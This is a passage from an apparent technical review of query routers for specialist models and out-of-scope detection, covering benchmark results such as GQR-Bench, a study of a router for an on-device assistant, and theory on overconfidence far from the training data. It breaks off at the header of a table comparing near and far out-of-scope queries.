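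Language models may lose some of this advantage as the number of intents grows. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that every language model tested detected out-of-scope queries better when the prompt listed fewer intents. For Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1, the shorter list raised accuracy over all queries by 8% to 12%. A router with three specialists is unlikely to have this problem, but one with a hundred may need to shorten its list of specialists before prompting the model.

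### A separate gate for 70 actions

Lee's study of an on-device assistant measures selection and abstention separately. The assistant's 70 actions take the place of specialists, and its fallback is to chat or to delegate the request to a server. Of the 600 requests, 330 call for an action, 60 call for an action but omit a required detail, 60 are small talk and 150 need the server. About half of the 330 closely follow the wording of the catalogue's action descriptions, and the rest paraphrase them.

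The simplest router in the study ranked the actions with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, over sequences of three characters. It sent 134 of the 150 server requests to a local action. A second router applied fixed rules, BM25 and a neural encoder in turn to a single pool of options. The third had a separate gate that used the encoder to decide whether any action applied and, if so, BM25 chose one.

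| | BM25 alone | Single pool, several methods | Separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server requests sent to a local action | 134 of 150 | 54 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| Wrong actions that would change something on the device | 269 of 600 | 184 of 600 | 43 of 600 |
| Requests handled correctly | 36.7% | 50.8% | 59.2% |

The drop from 134 to 12 exaggerates the benefit of separation, because BM25 alone had almost no way to refuse and delegated only 5 of the 600 requests. The drop from 54 to 12 is the fairer comparison, since the single-pool router also had an encoder.

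BM25 chose the right action for 162 of 164 requests when the words matched, and for 85 of 166 paraphrases. When Lee cut the list to seven candidates that always included the right one, its accuracy on paraphrases rose from 51% to an average of 82.5%. Keyword search can therefore be a good selector for a system with few specialists, or one whose users phrase requests as the catalogue does.

The same scores were less useful for deciding when to abstain. Lee tested how well six measures based on them, such as the top score and its lead over the runner-up, separated paraphrased valid requests from requests that no action fits. Their AUCs ranged from 0.480 to 0.610. The combined gate, which also used request length, reached only 0.697. Two encoders, language models that convert text into numbers representing its meaning, reached 0.806 and 0.803 without any training on the task. The first encoder's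 advantage over the combined gate was 0.109 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.159), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lee also tried to improve the keyword scores by calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, about 80% of requests with a score of 0.8 are in scope. Platt scaling, a common method, reduced the average calibration error from 0.101 to 0.041. But the AUC for paraphrases barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, and a second method lowered it to 0.685. Calibration stretches or compresses the scale without reordering the requests, so an unmatched request that outscored a valid one doesn't fall below it afterwards.

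The final version of the router carries out the action if the gate's abstention score is low and chats or delegates if it is high. Scores in between fall in a confirmation band, where the router shows the user its first candidate and, if the user says no, one alternative. With this band, 9 of the 150 server requests led to a local action, and the share of requests handled correctly rose from 59.2% to 64.5%.

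Those figures assume a simulated user who always approves the right action and rejects every wrong one. The band covered 57 requests, and the first candidate was right for about 21 of them, so a real user would have to reject it more often than approve it. The router also delegated 224 requests to the server, although only 150 needed it, so the device could have handled at least 74 of them.

Lee wrote all the requests and chose what share were paraphrases and what share were server requests, so the error rates don't predict how often a router would err with real users. The study also covers only one catalogue. It gives good evidence that encoders separate these requests better than keyword scores do, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be for a router in front of specialist models.

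### One decision or two

In a 2026 paper, Šléher and colleagues argue against deciding separately whether any specialist applies and which one. Pairing a classifier with a separate guardrail, which checks whether the system should handle the query at all, means running two components on every request and splitting what they regard as a single judgement about meaning between two thresholds. If the components disagree, their errors compound. The researchers argue that a single router with a reject option can treat dispatch and refusal as one calibrated decision.

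Errors from the gate and the selector compound. If the gate accepts 95% of valid queries and the selector sends 95% of those to the right specialist, in-scope accuracy is $0.95\times0.95\approx0.90$. The selector can't recover a valid query that the gate has refused, even if it would have chosen the right specialist. A joint router can also refuse or misroute valid queries, so this calculation doesn't show that joint routing would produce fewer errors.

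Whether making two separate decisions takes too much computation depends on the components. In Lee's router, the gate and selector took 13.9 milliseconds in total on an ordinary processor, of which keyword ranking took about 0.14. Lee also tried using the same encoder for both decisions, which took 13.7 milliseconds and performed about as well. Making both decisions therefore doesn't require two slow models. Computation is a stronger objection when both components are large language models, or when the guardrail is a separate service.

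Šléher and colleagues didn't test a classifier with a guardrail, so their experiments don't show that a joint router is better. In some of their joint routers, higher accuracy on one decision came with lower accuracy on the other. Adding examples to the prompt raised the in-scope accuracy of Granite 4 Tiny, a small model, from 37% to 95% but cut its rejection accuracy from almost 100% to 67%. Larger models did well on both, and Šléher and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in the task.

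Lee found a similar trade-off in an earlier study, *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), in which language models had to write their tool calls in a fixed format. Compared with free text, the fixed format raised tool-selection accuracy in all six combinations tested and lowered abstention accuracy in five. For the smallest model in English, selection accuracy rose by 17 percentage points and abstention accuracy fell by 29.5. The format made this model more likely to name a tool, even when none applied. With a separate gate, builders can change the selector's output format without affecting the decision to abstain.

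But the newer study also has a result favouring joint decisions. Qwen3-4B, a language model that made both decisions, handled 67.3% of the 600 requests correctly when given the whole catalogue, and 70.5% when given a shortlist of five from keyword search. The router with a separate gate handled 64.5% correctly, even with the simulated user's help. Lee rejected the language model because it took over a second per request on a graphics processor. Another language model, LFM2.5-2.6B, scored only 44.2% and 54.0% in the same two tests, so joint decisions seem to need a capable enough model.

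Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they removed their gate and had the next model in the chain reject unmatched queries instead. With a quarter of the CLINC150 intents in scope, the F1 score for unmatched queries (the harmonic mean of rejection accuracy and the share of refusals that were correct) fell from 95.0 to 76.9. On Banking77 it fell only from 94.0 to 91.3.

The gate used a different language model from the one that took over its job, so these drops don't isolate the effect of having a separate gate. Xu and colleagues also tried the second model, SmolLM, in every position, including the gate. On CLINC150, the version with a separate gate still scored higher than the version without one, 91.0 against 76.9. But it scored lower on StackOverflow, a set of programming questions (45.0 against 88.3), and on Banking77 (64.4 against 91.3). A separate gate can evidently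 be much worse than none if its model doesn't place in-scope queries close together.

The full system was also worse than several older methods at choosing the correct intent. With three-quarters of the CLINC150 intents in scope, its average F1 score for the known intents was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for the best alternative. Xu and colleagues blame the models that choose the intent, and suggest replacing them. The gate may also have lowered the score by refusing valid queries.

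Theory doesn't settle the dispute either. The rule for refusing a query depends on two quantities, but one model can estimate both. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves guarantees for training the predictor and the rejector together and for training the rejector afterwards. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* favours joint training where practical, because each part can adapt to the other, but notes that it usually takes more computation and a specially designed algorithm.

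A fair test would use the same encoder and the same in-scope and unmatched training queries for both routers. The builders would set each router to refuse the same share of in-scope queries, say 5%, and then compare false acceptances, misrouting and total running time. They should score near-scope queries separately and repeat the test with 3, 30 and 150 specialists, because the number of specialists may affect a joint router more.

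Researchers comparing the two routers should also record what the selector would have done with every query the gate refused. If the two-part router makes more errors, and many of them are valid queries that the selector would have placed correctly, Šléher and colleagues are right about compounding. If the joint router accepts more unmatched queries at the same refusal rate, and the gap widens as specialists are added, that would favour a separate gate.

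## Choosing the classifier that routes

Each of these designs depends on a classifier that turns a query into scores or a label. These classifiers range from word-based ones that take less than a tenth of a millisecond to language models that take over half a second. GQR-Bench, the test built around law, finance and health, compares most of them on the same queries. Some of the classifiers that sort valid queries best are among the worst at refusing unmatched ones.

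### How each classifier accepts or refuses a query

A bag-of-words classifier looks at which words a query contains and ignores their order. WideMLP, the most successful one in GQR-Bench, has a learned list of 1,024 numbers for each word. It combines the lists for the words in the query, giving more weight to rare words, and computes one output $z_k$ for each specialist $k$. The sigmoid function turns each output into a separate probability:

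$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}.$$

The router forwards the query to the specialist with the highest $p_k$, or abstains if every $p_k$ is below a threshold. Softmax weights always sum to one, but these probabilities can all be low at once. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_k\left[y_k\log p_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\right],$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct specialist and 0 for the others. The question about the landlord and the deposit therefore pushes the law output up and the finance and health outputs down.

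In GQR-Bench, however, the only negative examples for the law output come from finance and health. The classifier learns to tell law from those two fields, but its training data contains no questions about other subjects, such as dogs or operas. The same is true of every classifier that Šléher and colleagues trained for the benchmark.

They also tested fastText, which represents a query by combining ready-made vectors for its words and word fragments, so it can handle words that weren't in its training data. They trained one yes-or-no fastText classifier for each of the three fields, and the router abstains if all three return "no".

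Routing by embedding similarity needs no training. The builders write a few example queries for each specialist, and an encoder converts them into vectors. When a new query arrives, the router converts it too and finds the specialist whose examples lie closest. If none is close enough, the router abstains. Builders with more data can keep the encoder as it is and train a classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM), on its vectors. An SVM separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

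Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder. Šléher and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of BERT with one sigmoid output per field and applied a threshold, as they did for WideMLP.

A prompted language model reads a list of the fields and an instruction to answer with one label: "law", "finance", "healthcare" or "ood" (out of distribution). It rejects a query by answering "ood". There is no threshold to adjust, so builders who want a more cautious router have to change the prompt or the model.

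### Results on GQR-Bench

GQR-Bench has about 9,600 training queries and 3,000 test queries for each field. The seven rejection sets appear only in the test. Five contain toxic, offensive or hateful text, including one set in Danish and one in Slovak. The other two contain general web questions and questions about machine learning.

| Router | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Harmonic mean | Time per query |
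|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.66% | 88.00% | 91.67 | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.70% | 87.85% | 91.61 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.49% | 91.25% | 87.74 | 3.6 ms |
| SVM on BGE embeddings | 99.42% | 71.15% | 82.94 | 1.5 ms |
| fastText | 95.80% | 68.85% | 80.12 | 0.09 ms |
| Embedding similarity, MiniLM | 90.00% | 42.45% | 57.69 | 35 ms |
| Embedding similarity, BGE | 90.70% | 35.39% | 50.91 | 36 ms |
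| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.90% | 19.80% | 33.05 | 3.5 ms |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 99.94% | 19.74% | 32.97 | 8.8 ms |

BERT sent 99.9% of valid queries to the right field, but it also forwarded about four-fifths of the queries that matched no field. A builder who tested only valid queries would have chosen one of the two BERT models. The test's design may also have raised their accuracy on valid queries, because all the queries for a field come from one dataset and a classifier can partly tell the fields apart by style.

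Šléher and colleagues recommend WideMLP as the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Its harmonic mean is about 96% of Llama's, and it is about 17 times as fast. The paper's discussion puts the speed difference at two orders of magnitude, which is true of GPT-4o-mini but not of the local Llama model. The value of this speed depends on what comes after the router. If the specialists are language models that take a second or more to answer, saving 59 milliseconds hardly matters, and WideMLP fails on 11 more valid queries in every hundred than Llama does. WideMLP is more attractive for a system that handles very many queries on cheap hardware.

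WideMLP's score is probably a little optimistic. The rejection sets have no validation split, so only the test results could show that a threshold of 0.99 was better than 0.75, and a builder without unmatched queries would not have known this. At 0.75, WideMLP's in-scope accuracy was 93.67% and its rejection accuracy 73.33%, for a harmonic mean of 82.26.

### What the rejection average hides

The rejection accuracies in the table weight the seven sets equally, although one has 5,935 queries and another has 128. The prompted language models did badly only on the smaller of these, a set of machine-learning questions. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 46.09% of them and GPT-4o-mini 45.31%, but each rejected over 90% of every other set. With so few questions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

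If every query counts equally instead, rejection accuracy rises to about 95% for Llama and about 92% for WideMLP. Llama then leads at rejection too, and its lead in the harmonic mean grows from four points to seven. The 2026 follow-up describes its rejection accuracy as weighted by the size of each set, but its published figures match the simple average. Its scores are therefore comparable with the earlier ones, though anyone who follows its description will get different numbers.

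Averaging also gives most of the weight to toxic text, which makes up five of the seven sets. Separating the kinds of query changes the ranking.

| Router | Toxic text (average of five sets) | Web questions | Machine-learning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 91% | 46% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| SVM on BGE embeddings | 68% | 60% | 97% |
| fastText | 70% | 70% | 63% |
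| Embedding similarity, MiniLM | 30% | 97% | 49% |
| Embedding similarity, BGE | 24% | 95% | 31% |
| BERT | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | 15% | 62% | 0% |

Embedding similarity rejected almost all of the web questions, and its poor average comes mostly from toxic text. Šléher and colleagues attribute its weak rejection to the lack of unmatched training examples, but the other classifiers had none either. More training isn't always better, as a comparison of the two routers that use BGE, a small encoder, shows. The SVM, which learned from thousands of queries per field, rejected far more toxic text than the similarity router but far fewer web questions. For an internal company assistant, which receives little abuse, embedding similarity may work much better than its average score.

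WideMLP's results don't necessarily contradict Lee's finding that encoders are better than keyword search at deciding when to abstain. WideMLP had trained on about 29,000 queries, whereas Lee's keyword formula had no training, and Lee's unmatched requests were closer to the valid ones.

A safety filter can't replace a scope gate, because it is designed to accept harmless queries even when they are out of scope. Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that judges whether text is safe, rejected 93% of the largest hate-speech set but only 0.1% of the web questions and none of the machine-learning questions, all of which are harmless. NeMo Guardrails, a framework for adding such checks to a language model, can also be set up to refuse off-topic queries. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected 80% of the machine-learning questions but accepted only 73% of the valid queries.

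### Twenty-two language models as routers

In July 2026 Šléher and colleagues tested 22 open-weight language models, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on GQR-Bench. Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 96.01. It routed 94.69% of the valid queries correctly and rejected 97.37% of the unmatched ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.65 and Gemma 3 12B scored 95.57.

These scores are too close to rank the models, especially since each comes from a single run. Šléher and colleagues conclude that the benchmark saturates once a model is capable enough. All three models rejected at least 99% of the machine-learning questions on which Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini had failed. The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because the prompt's wording can also change this result greatly.

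The smallest models could neither route nor refuse reliably. Gemma 3 270M routed half of the valid queries correctly and rejected under 5% of the unmatched ones, for a score of 8.30. Gemma 3 1B scored 42.22 and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 60.35.

Several larger models failed by refusing far too many queries, in some cases nearly all of them. Llama 3.2 3B was the most extreme, followed by Granite 4 Tiny, which has 7 billion parameters. Mistral 7B rejected 99.29% of the unmatched queries but routed only 69.53% of the valid ones correctly. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5 2B scored about 90% on both. Nine of the 22 models scored below WideMLP when given the standard prompt.

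Šléher and colleagues think the models that refused too often had knowledge of the subjects but failed to commit to one of the permitted labels. They acknowledge that the test can't distinguish this from a lack of knowledge or a tendency to refuse on principle, since all three lead to the same wrong label.

To see whether better prompts would help, they added correctly labeled example queries to seven models' prompts. A program tried several sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on held-out queries.

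| Model | In-scope accuracy, before and after | Rejection accuracy, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Tiny | 37.3% → 94.9% | 99.8% → 67.2% | 54.3 → 78.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5% → 87.9% | 99.3% → 94.0% | 81.8 → 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.4% → 93.8% | 90.7% → 56.4% | 90.6 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.5% → 94.5% | 96.7% → 97.0% | 94.6 → 95.7 |

The examples made Granite 4 Tiny and Mistral 7B much more useful, but both rejected somewhat fewer unmatched queries. Qwen3.5 2B had little to gain, and its rejection of machine-learning questions fell from 77% to 2%. The two models that improved on both measures were the largest of the seven, Qwen3.5 9B, and the smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B, though the smallest still rejected only 54% of the unmatched queries. Rejection probably fell in the other models because the examples came from GQR-Bench's training queries, which as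 published include no unmatched ones. A prompt that shows only accepted queries may well teach a small model to accept. Builders could test this by adding a few rejected queries to the examples.

The format of the prompt also affected accuracy. A rewritten prompt without examples raised Granite 4 Tiny's in-scope accuracy from 37% to 91% but lowered its rejection accuracy from almost 100% to 76%. The same rewrite had the opposite effect on Qwen3.5 0.8B, cutting in-scope accuracy from 80% to 11% and raising rejection accuracy from 49% to almost 100%. A prompt that works for one model may therefore fail with another, so builders have to repeat the whole test when they change the model or the prompt. Longer prompts were also slower, taking 50 to 280 milliseconds per query compared with 20 to 50 for the standard prompt.

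Builders can also fine-tune a small language model for routing. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 0.6B to choose among search agents for 11 domains, such as finance, patents and genomics. Before training, the model chose the right agents for 44% of a hundred sample queries. After training on 56,000 labelled queries from search logs, it matched the labels on 89.4% of its test queries.

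A second stage of training rewarded the router for the quality of the search results as well as for choosing the right topic, to teach it when a specialist that matches the topic still retrieves poor results. For a query about the structure of a protein, for example, the final router chose the academic agent, while two larger language models chose genomics. On queries that it redirected in this way, its results scored 0.918 on NDCG@10, compared with 0.539 and 0.490 for the larger models. The router took about 120 milliseconds per query.

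NDCG@10 normally measures how well the top ten results are ordered by relevance, with 1 as the best score. Kondapalli and colleagues compare each list only with the best ordering of the same results, so ten equally mediocre results would also score 1. The gain may therefore come largely from avoiding searches that find nothing relevant. Another language model judged the relevance, and most of the paper's authors work for the search company Valyu AI. The router is not a scope gate, because it falls back on general agents and never refuses a query.

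### A separate gate for each specialist

These routers all compare the specialists inside one component, or at least train on queries from all of them. The alternative is to give each specialist its own gate, trained only on that specialist's data. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) does this for image classifiers that are added one at a time, when the data for earlier ones may no longer be available.

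Each gate is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs squeezes a description of the image through 100 numbers. An autoencoder trained on birds learns which variations matter for rebuilding pictures of birds, so it should rebuild other kinds of picture less well. For a new image, the system measures the reconstruction error $e_i$ of each autoencoder and converts the errors into probabilities:

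$$p_i=\frac{e^{-e_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j/T}},\qquad T=2.$$

The specialist whose autoencoder has the lowest error receives the image.

With three specialists, for scenes, birds and flowers, the gates chose the right specialist for 99.2% of the test images. With six specialists, they were right for 97.6%, while a single classifier trained on the data for all six tasks was right for 97.8%. That classifier was less accurate when limited to a few stored images per task, and it needed about 2,000 per task to approach the gates' accuracy.

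Aljundi and colleagues also tested a system without gates, which ran all six specialists and used the answer of the most confident one. It classified 48.7% of the images correctly on average, compared with 67.3% for the system with gates. On pictures of human actions, the figures were 8.2% without gates and 49.5% with them. A specialist's confidence in its answer is evidently a poor sign that the image falls within its specialty.

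Expert Gate has no reject option. It uses a softmax to turn the autoencoders' reconstruction errors into probabilities, so an image that every autoencoder reconstructs badly still gets probabilities that sum to one. Aljundi and colleagues use a threshold only to activate several specialists when an image seems to suit more than one. Builders who want the system to refuse images could set a limit on the raw error of the best autoencoder, though the paper doesn't test this.

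The six tasks are also easy to tell apart. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder case, in which five specialists each recognise two handwritten digits. Expert Gate's overall accuracy was only 43.2%. Other systems in the study classified over 99% of the digits correctly when told which pair each one came from, so most of Expert Gate's errors probably came from choosing the wrong specialist. Law and finance questions have much in common, so gates of this type could have similar trouble telling them apart.

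### How choosing a specialist depends on recognising its scope

Kim and colleagues proved that choosing the right specialist and recognising each specialist's scope are closely connected. They measure both by cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the correct answer. The loss is zero when the model is completely confident in that answer.

Suppose a router assigns a probability to each of three specialists and gives law, the correct one, 0.9. Finance and health must share the remaining 0.1. If the builders use these numbers as three separate gates, the law gate accepts the query with probability 0.9, and the other two each reject it with probability at least 0.9. So no gate has a higher loss than the router.

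The theorem also works in the other direction. Let $g_k$ be the probability that gate $k$ assigns to the query being in its scope. Dividing each by their sum produces a router:

$$r_k=\frac{g_k}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

If the loss of gate $k$ is at most $\delta_k$ and the query belongs to specialist $c$, then the router's loss is at most

$$e^{\delta_c}\sum_k\left(1-e^{-\delta_k}\right).$$

This limit goes to zero as the gates improve, but it grows with the number of specialists. If the law gate accepts a legal query with probability 0.9 and two other gates accept it with probability 0.1 each, the router gives law a probability of $0.9/1.1$, or 82%. With 29 other gates at 0.1, the probability is $0.9/3.8$, or 24%. Law still ranks first, but with much less certainty, so the gates have to become more accurate as the system grows.

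In image experiments, better scope detection went with better overall accuracy. In one system, whose ten specialists together covered 100 classes, switching to a stronger detection method raised the average AUC from 0.778 to 0.845 and the share of images classified correctly from 41.2% to 63.3%. Part of the gain came from better specialists, since the new method also raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0% when the system was told which specialist to use.

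The theorem assumes that scopes don't overlap and that every query belongs to one of them. It therefore doesn't cover a question that fits both law and finance, or one that fits no scope. Unmatched queries were a problem for BERT on GQR-Bench, where it told the three fields apart almost perfectly but rejected only a fifth of the queries from outside them.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, extended the result to unmatched queries by adding an outcome for them. Its weight is the product of the gates' rejection probabilities, so it is high only when all the gates reject:

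$$r_{none}=\frac{\prod_k(1-g_k)}{\sum_k g_k+\prod_k(1-g_k)},\qquad r_k=\frac{g_k}{\sum_j g_j+\prod_j(1-g_j)}.$$

The tenant's question and the neural-network question from the first example show how this works, if the earlier scores serve as the gates' probabilities.

| | Law gate | Finance gate | Health gate | Law, original formula | Law, extended formula | None, extended formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
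| Tenant's deposit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Neural network | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The original formula makes law the best choice for both queries. The extended formula still routes the tenant's query to law but rejects the neural-network query. It also gives builders a simple way to combine separate gates into a router that can abstain.

This approach works only if the gates recognise queries that match no specialist as well as those that belong to other specialists, and the theorem doesn't show how to train such gates. Separately trained gates can also produce scores on different scales, so that one gate's 0.7 means the same as another's 0.4. Kim and colleagues (2022) corrected for this by rescaling each gate's output using a few stored examples from earlier tasks, which raised the accuracy of their ten-specialist system from 63.3% to 65.2%. Expert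 Gate avoids part of the problem by standardising the input to every autoencoder in the same way.

*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that builders who still have the other specialists' data can choose a specialist better with a likelihood ratio than with an ordinary detector of unfamiliar inputs. The ratio compares how probable an input is under one task with how probable it is under an alternative. This should help with queries that might fit two specialists, but examples from known specialists can't represent everything that users may ask outside those specialists' tasks.

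### Adding a specialist

Suppose the operator of the law, finance and health system adds a specialist in veterinary medicine. The work this takes depends on the classifier.

| Classifier | What the new specialist needs |
|---|---|
| WideMLP or a fine-tuned encoder | A new output and retraining on queries for all four specialists |
| One yes-or-no classifier per field, such as fastText | A new classifier trained on veterinary queries and the other fields' queries, and probably retraining of the health classifier |
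| Embedding similarity | A few example queries |
| Prompted language model | A new label and description in the prompt |
| Expert Gate | A new autoencoder trained only on veterinary data |

Retraining is a serious problem when the old data are missing, for instance because the operator bought a specialist from another company. The gates that Chen and colleagues built for existing experts have this limitation, because they train each gate to output "yes" on its own expert's data and "no" on the other experts' data. They suggest that unrelated data might replace the other experts' data. Their second design uses a single universal gate that evaluates any expert from its internal activity. New experts therefore need no new gate, but every expert still has to run on every query.

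Kondapalli and colleagues trained a router that outputs a number representing a combination of its 11 agents. Adding a twelfth agent would mean extending this numeric code and training the router to use it, which they leave to future work.

Editing a prompt is the quickest change, but it can alter decisions about other fields. Language models tend to get worse at detecting unmatched queries as the list of options grows, and small changes of wording had large effects in the 2026 tests. Separate gates avoid this interference because adding one leaves the others unchanged. But each new gate may also accept unmatched queries that the others reject. If each gate wrongly accepts 1% of unmatched queries and their errors are independent, three gates together accept about 3% and thirty accept about 26%. In practice some errors will coincide, so the total will be lower.

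An unchanged health gate may also keep accepting queries that now belong to the new specialist. "How often should my dog take his kidney tablets?" used to be unmatched, but it is now in scope for the veterinary specialist, so sending it to health now counts as misrouting instead of false acceptance. The builders have to relabel it in the test set and remove similar questions from any examples used to train a "none" class. They also need new near-scope queries, such as one about a farmer's liability for a sick cow, which belongs to law even though it is full of veterinary words.

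## Why gates are confident about unfamiliar queries

Suppose the router for law, finance and health reads a question about neural networks and computes a score of −1 for law and −6 for each of the other fields. All three scores are low, which is right for an unmatched query. But softmax gives law a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-6}+e^{-6}}=\frac{1}{1+2e^{-5}}\approx0.987.$$

Scores of 9, 4 and 4 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A separate sigmoid for law uses only law's score of −1 and gives $1/(1+e^{1})\approx0.27$. With a threshold of 0.5, a softmax router forwards the question to the legal model, while a sigmoid router abstains.

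Sigmoids preserve information that softmax loses, but they can't correct a bad score. If the network has learned that "kidney" and "tablets" point to health, it may give the question about the dog's tablets a health score of 4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98. The fine-tuned BERT router in GQR-Bench had one sigmoid per field and still rejected only 19.80% of the unmatched queries. Sigmoids therefore neither explain nor prevent the high scores that networks give to queries unlike any in their training data.

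### Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many classifiers become almost certain about inputs that are far enough from anything they trained on. The theorem covers networks made of linear steps and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical weights in any of the regions described below. Then multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1.

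The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves outwards in a straight line can't return to a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, each score changes at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing score eventually exceeds the others, and the gap grows without limit.

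Suppose that, in the last region, an input multiplied by $\alpha$ scores $0.2\alpha-4$ for law, $0.1\alpha$ for finance and $-0.1\alpha$ for health. At $\alpha=50$, law leads finance by 6 to 5 and softmax gives it 0.73. At $\alpha=100$, it leads by 16 to 10 and gets 0.998. A confidence threshold can't catch such an input. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all the scores by a constant, only means that the input has to be further away. (Calibration also left the AUC of Lee's keyword scores almost unchanged.)

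Separate sigmoids avoid the problem in some directions. If every score falls as the input moves outwards, all the sigmoids approach zero and the router abstains, whereas softmax would still give a probability near 1 to the specialist whose score falls most slowly. But if any score rises, as the law score does here, its sigmoid approaches 1 too.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up the pixel values of random-noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, typically needed a factor of about 8, and one for handwritten digits needed 1.5. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values were outside the permitted range.

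Text inputs are even more restricted, since a router takes its word vectors from a fixed table and limits the length of queries. The theorem comes closest to applying to a simple ReLU router that adds up word vectors without averaging them, because pasting the same question ten times would multiply the input by ten.

It doesn't apply directly to encoders such as BERT, which contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. In tests with small networks on simple curves, the networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the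 training data, while those with it levelled off.

A bounded score can still be high. If the health score levels off at 4, the sigmoid gives 0.98 to every query in that direction. Ziomek and colleagues remove one cause of overconfidence in text routers, but they don't show that such routers will be cautious. BERT's failure on GQR-Bench probably has a simpler cause, since its training never penalised it for accepting an unmatched query.

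### Whether a gate can learn from in-scope examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm could learn to reject unmatched inputs without having seen one. The paper extends their 2022 conference paper on the same question. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ in-scope examples $S$ and picks a classifier from a set $H$. Rejection is learnable over a family of situations if

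$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R(h)\right]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to0,$$

for every situation in the family. Here $R$ is the expected error on the mixture of in-scope and unmatched inputs that the classifier will face. With enough examples, the algorithm must therefore do almost as well as the best classifier in $H$, whatever the unmatched inputs turn out to be.

No algorithm can learn to recognize unmatched queries in all situations from in-scope examples alone. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either in scope or unmatched. "How many tablets should he take?" may be about a child or a dog. The best decision depends on how often each kind of user asks, and in-scope examples contain no information about that.

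Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, learning can fail if $H$ has limited capacity, as ordinary neural networks do, and its classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs. The in-scope examples leave too many possible boundaries between accepted and rejected inputs.

Learning becomes possible again for a large enough network if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets the second condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. A guarantee that holds once the training set is large enough doesn't help if no training set could be that large.

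A more useful condition is that in-scope and unmatched inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that learning is possible under this condition. Their procedure accepts an input only if the training examples and the assumptions together show that it can't be unmatched. With a known gap, this becomes a simple distance-based gate that accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that lack of overlap alone isn't enough, even if the learner may use any rule and as many examples as a particular situation requires.

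For a router that reads text, the gap depends on how the encoder represents queries. Toxic posts may well lie far from legal questions, but a question about a dog's tablets may lie very close to one about a person's. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detecting such near cases is feasible.

The impossibility results concern guarantees across a whole family of situations, so they don't prove that a particular router will fail for its actual users. They also don't cover routers trained on unmatched examples, which Fang and colleagues excluded because such examples may not be available in practice.

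### Near-scope queries are close, not far

Near-scope queries cause overconfidence for a different reason. They share vocabulary and sentence structure with in-scope queries, so an encoder tends to place them near the training data. A distance-based gate then accepts them for the same reason a confidence-based gate does. The Mahalanobis gate in the banking test by Li and colleagues usually accepted them.

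Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, compared near and far out-of-scope queries for the same scopes. They trained five encoders on in-scope examples only and rejected queries whose highest softmax probability fell below a threshold. The near queries came from held-out banking or credit-card intents, and the far ones were CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. In a sample of 100 far queries, only four were related to banking and none to credit cards.

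The table gives the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, with ten training examples per intent.

| Scope | In-scope accuracy, near test | In-scope accuracy, far test | Rejection accuracy, near | Rejection accuracy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
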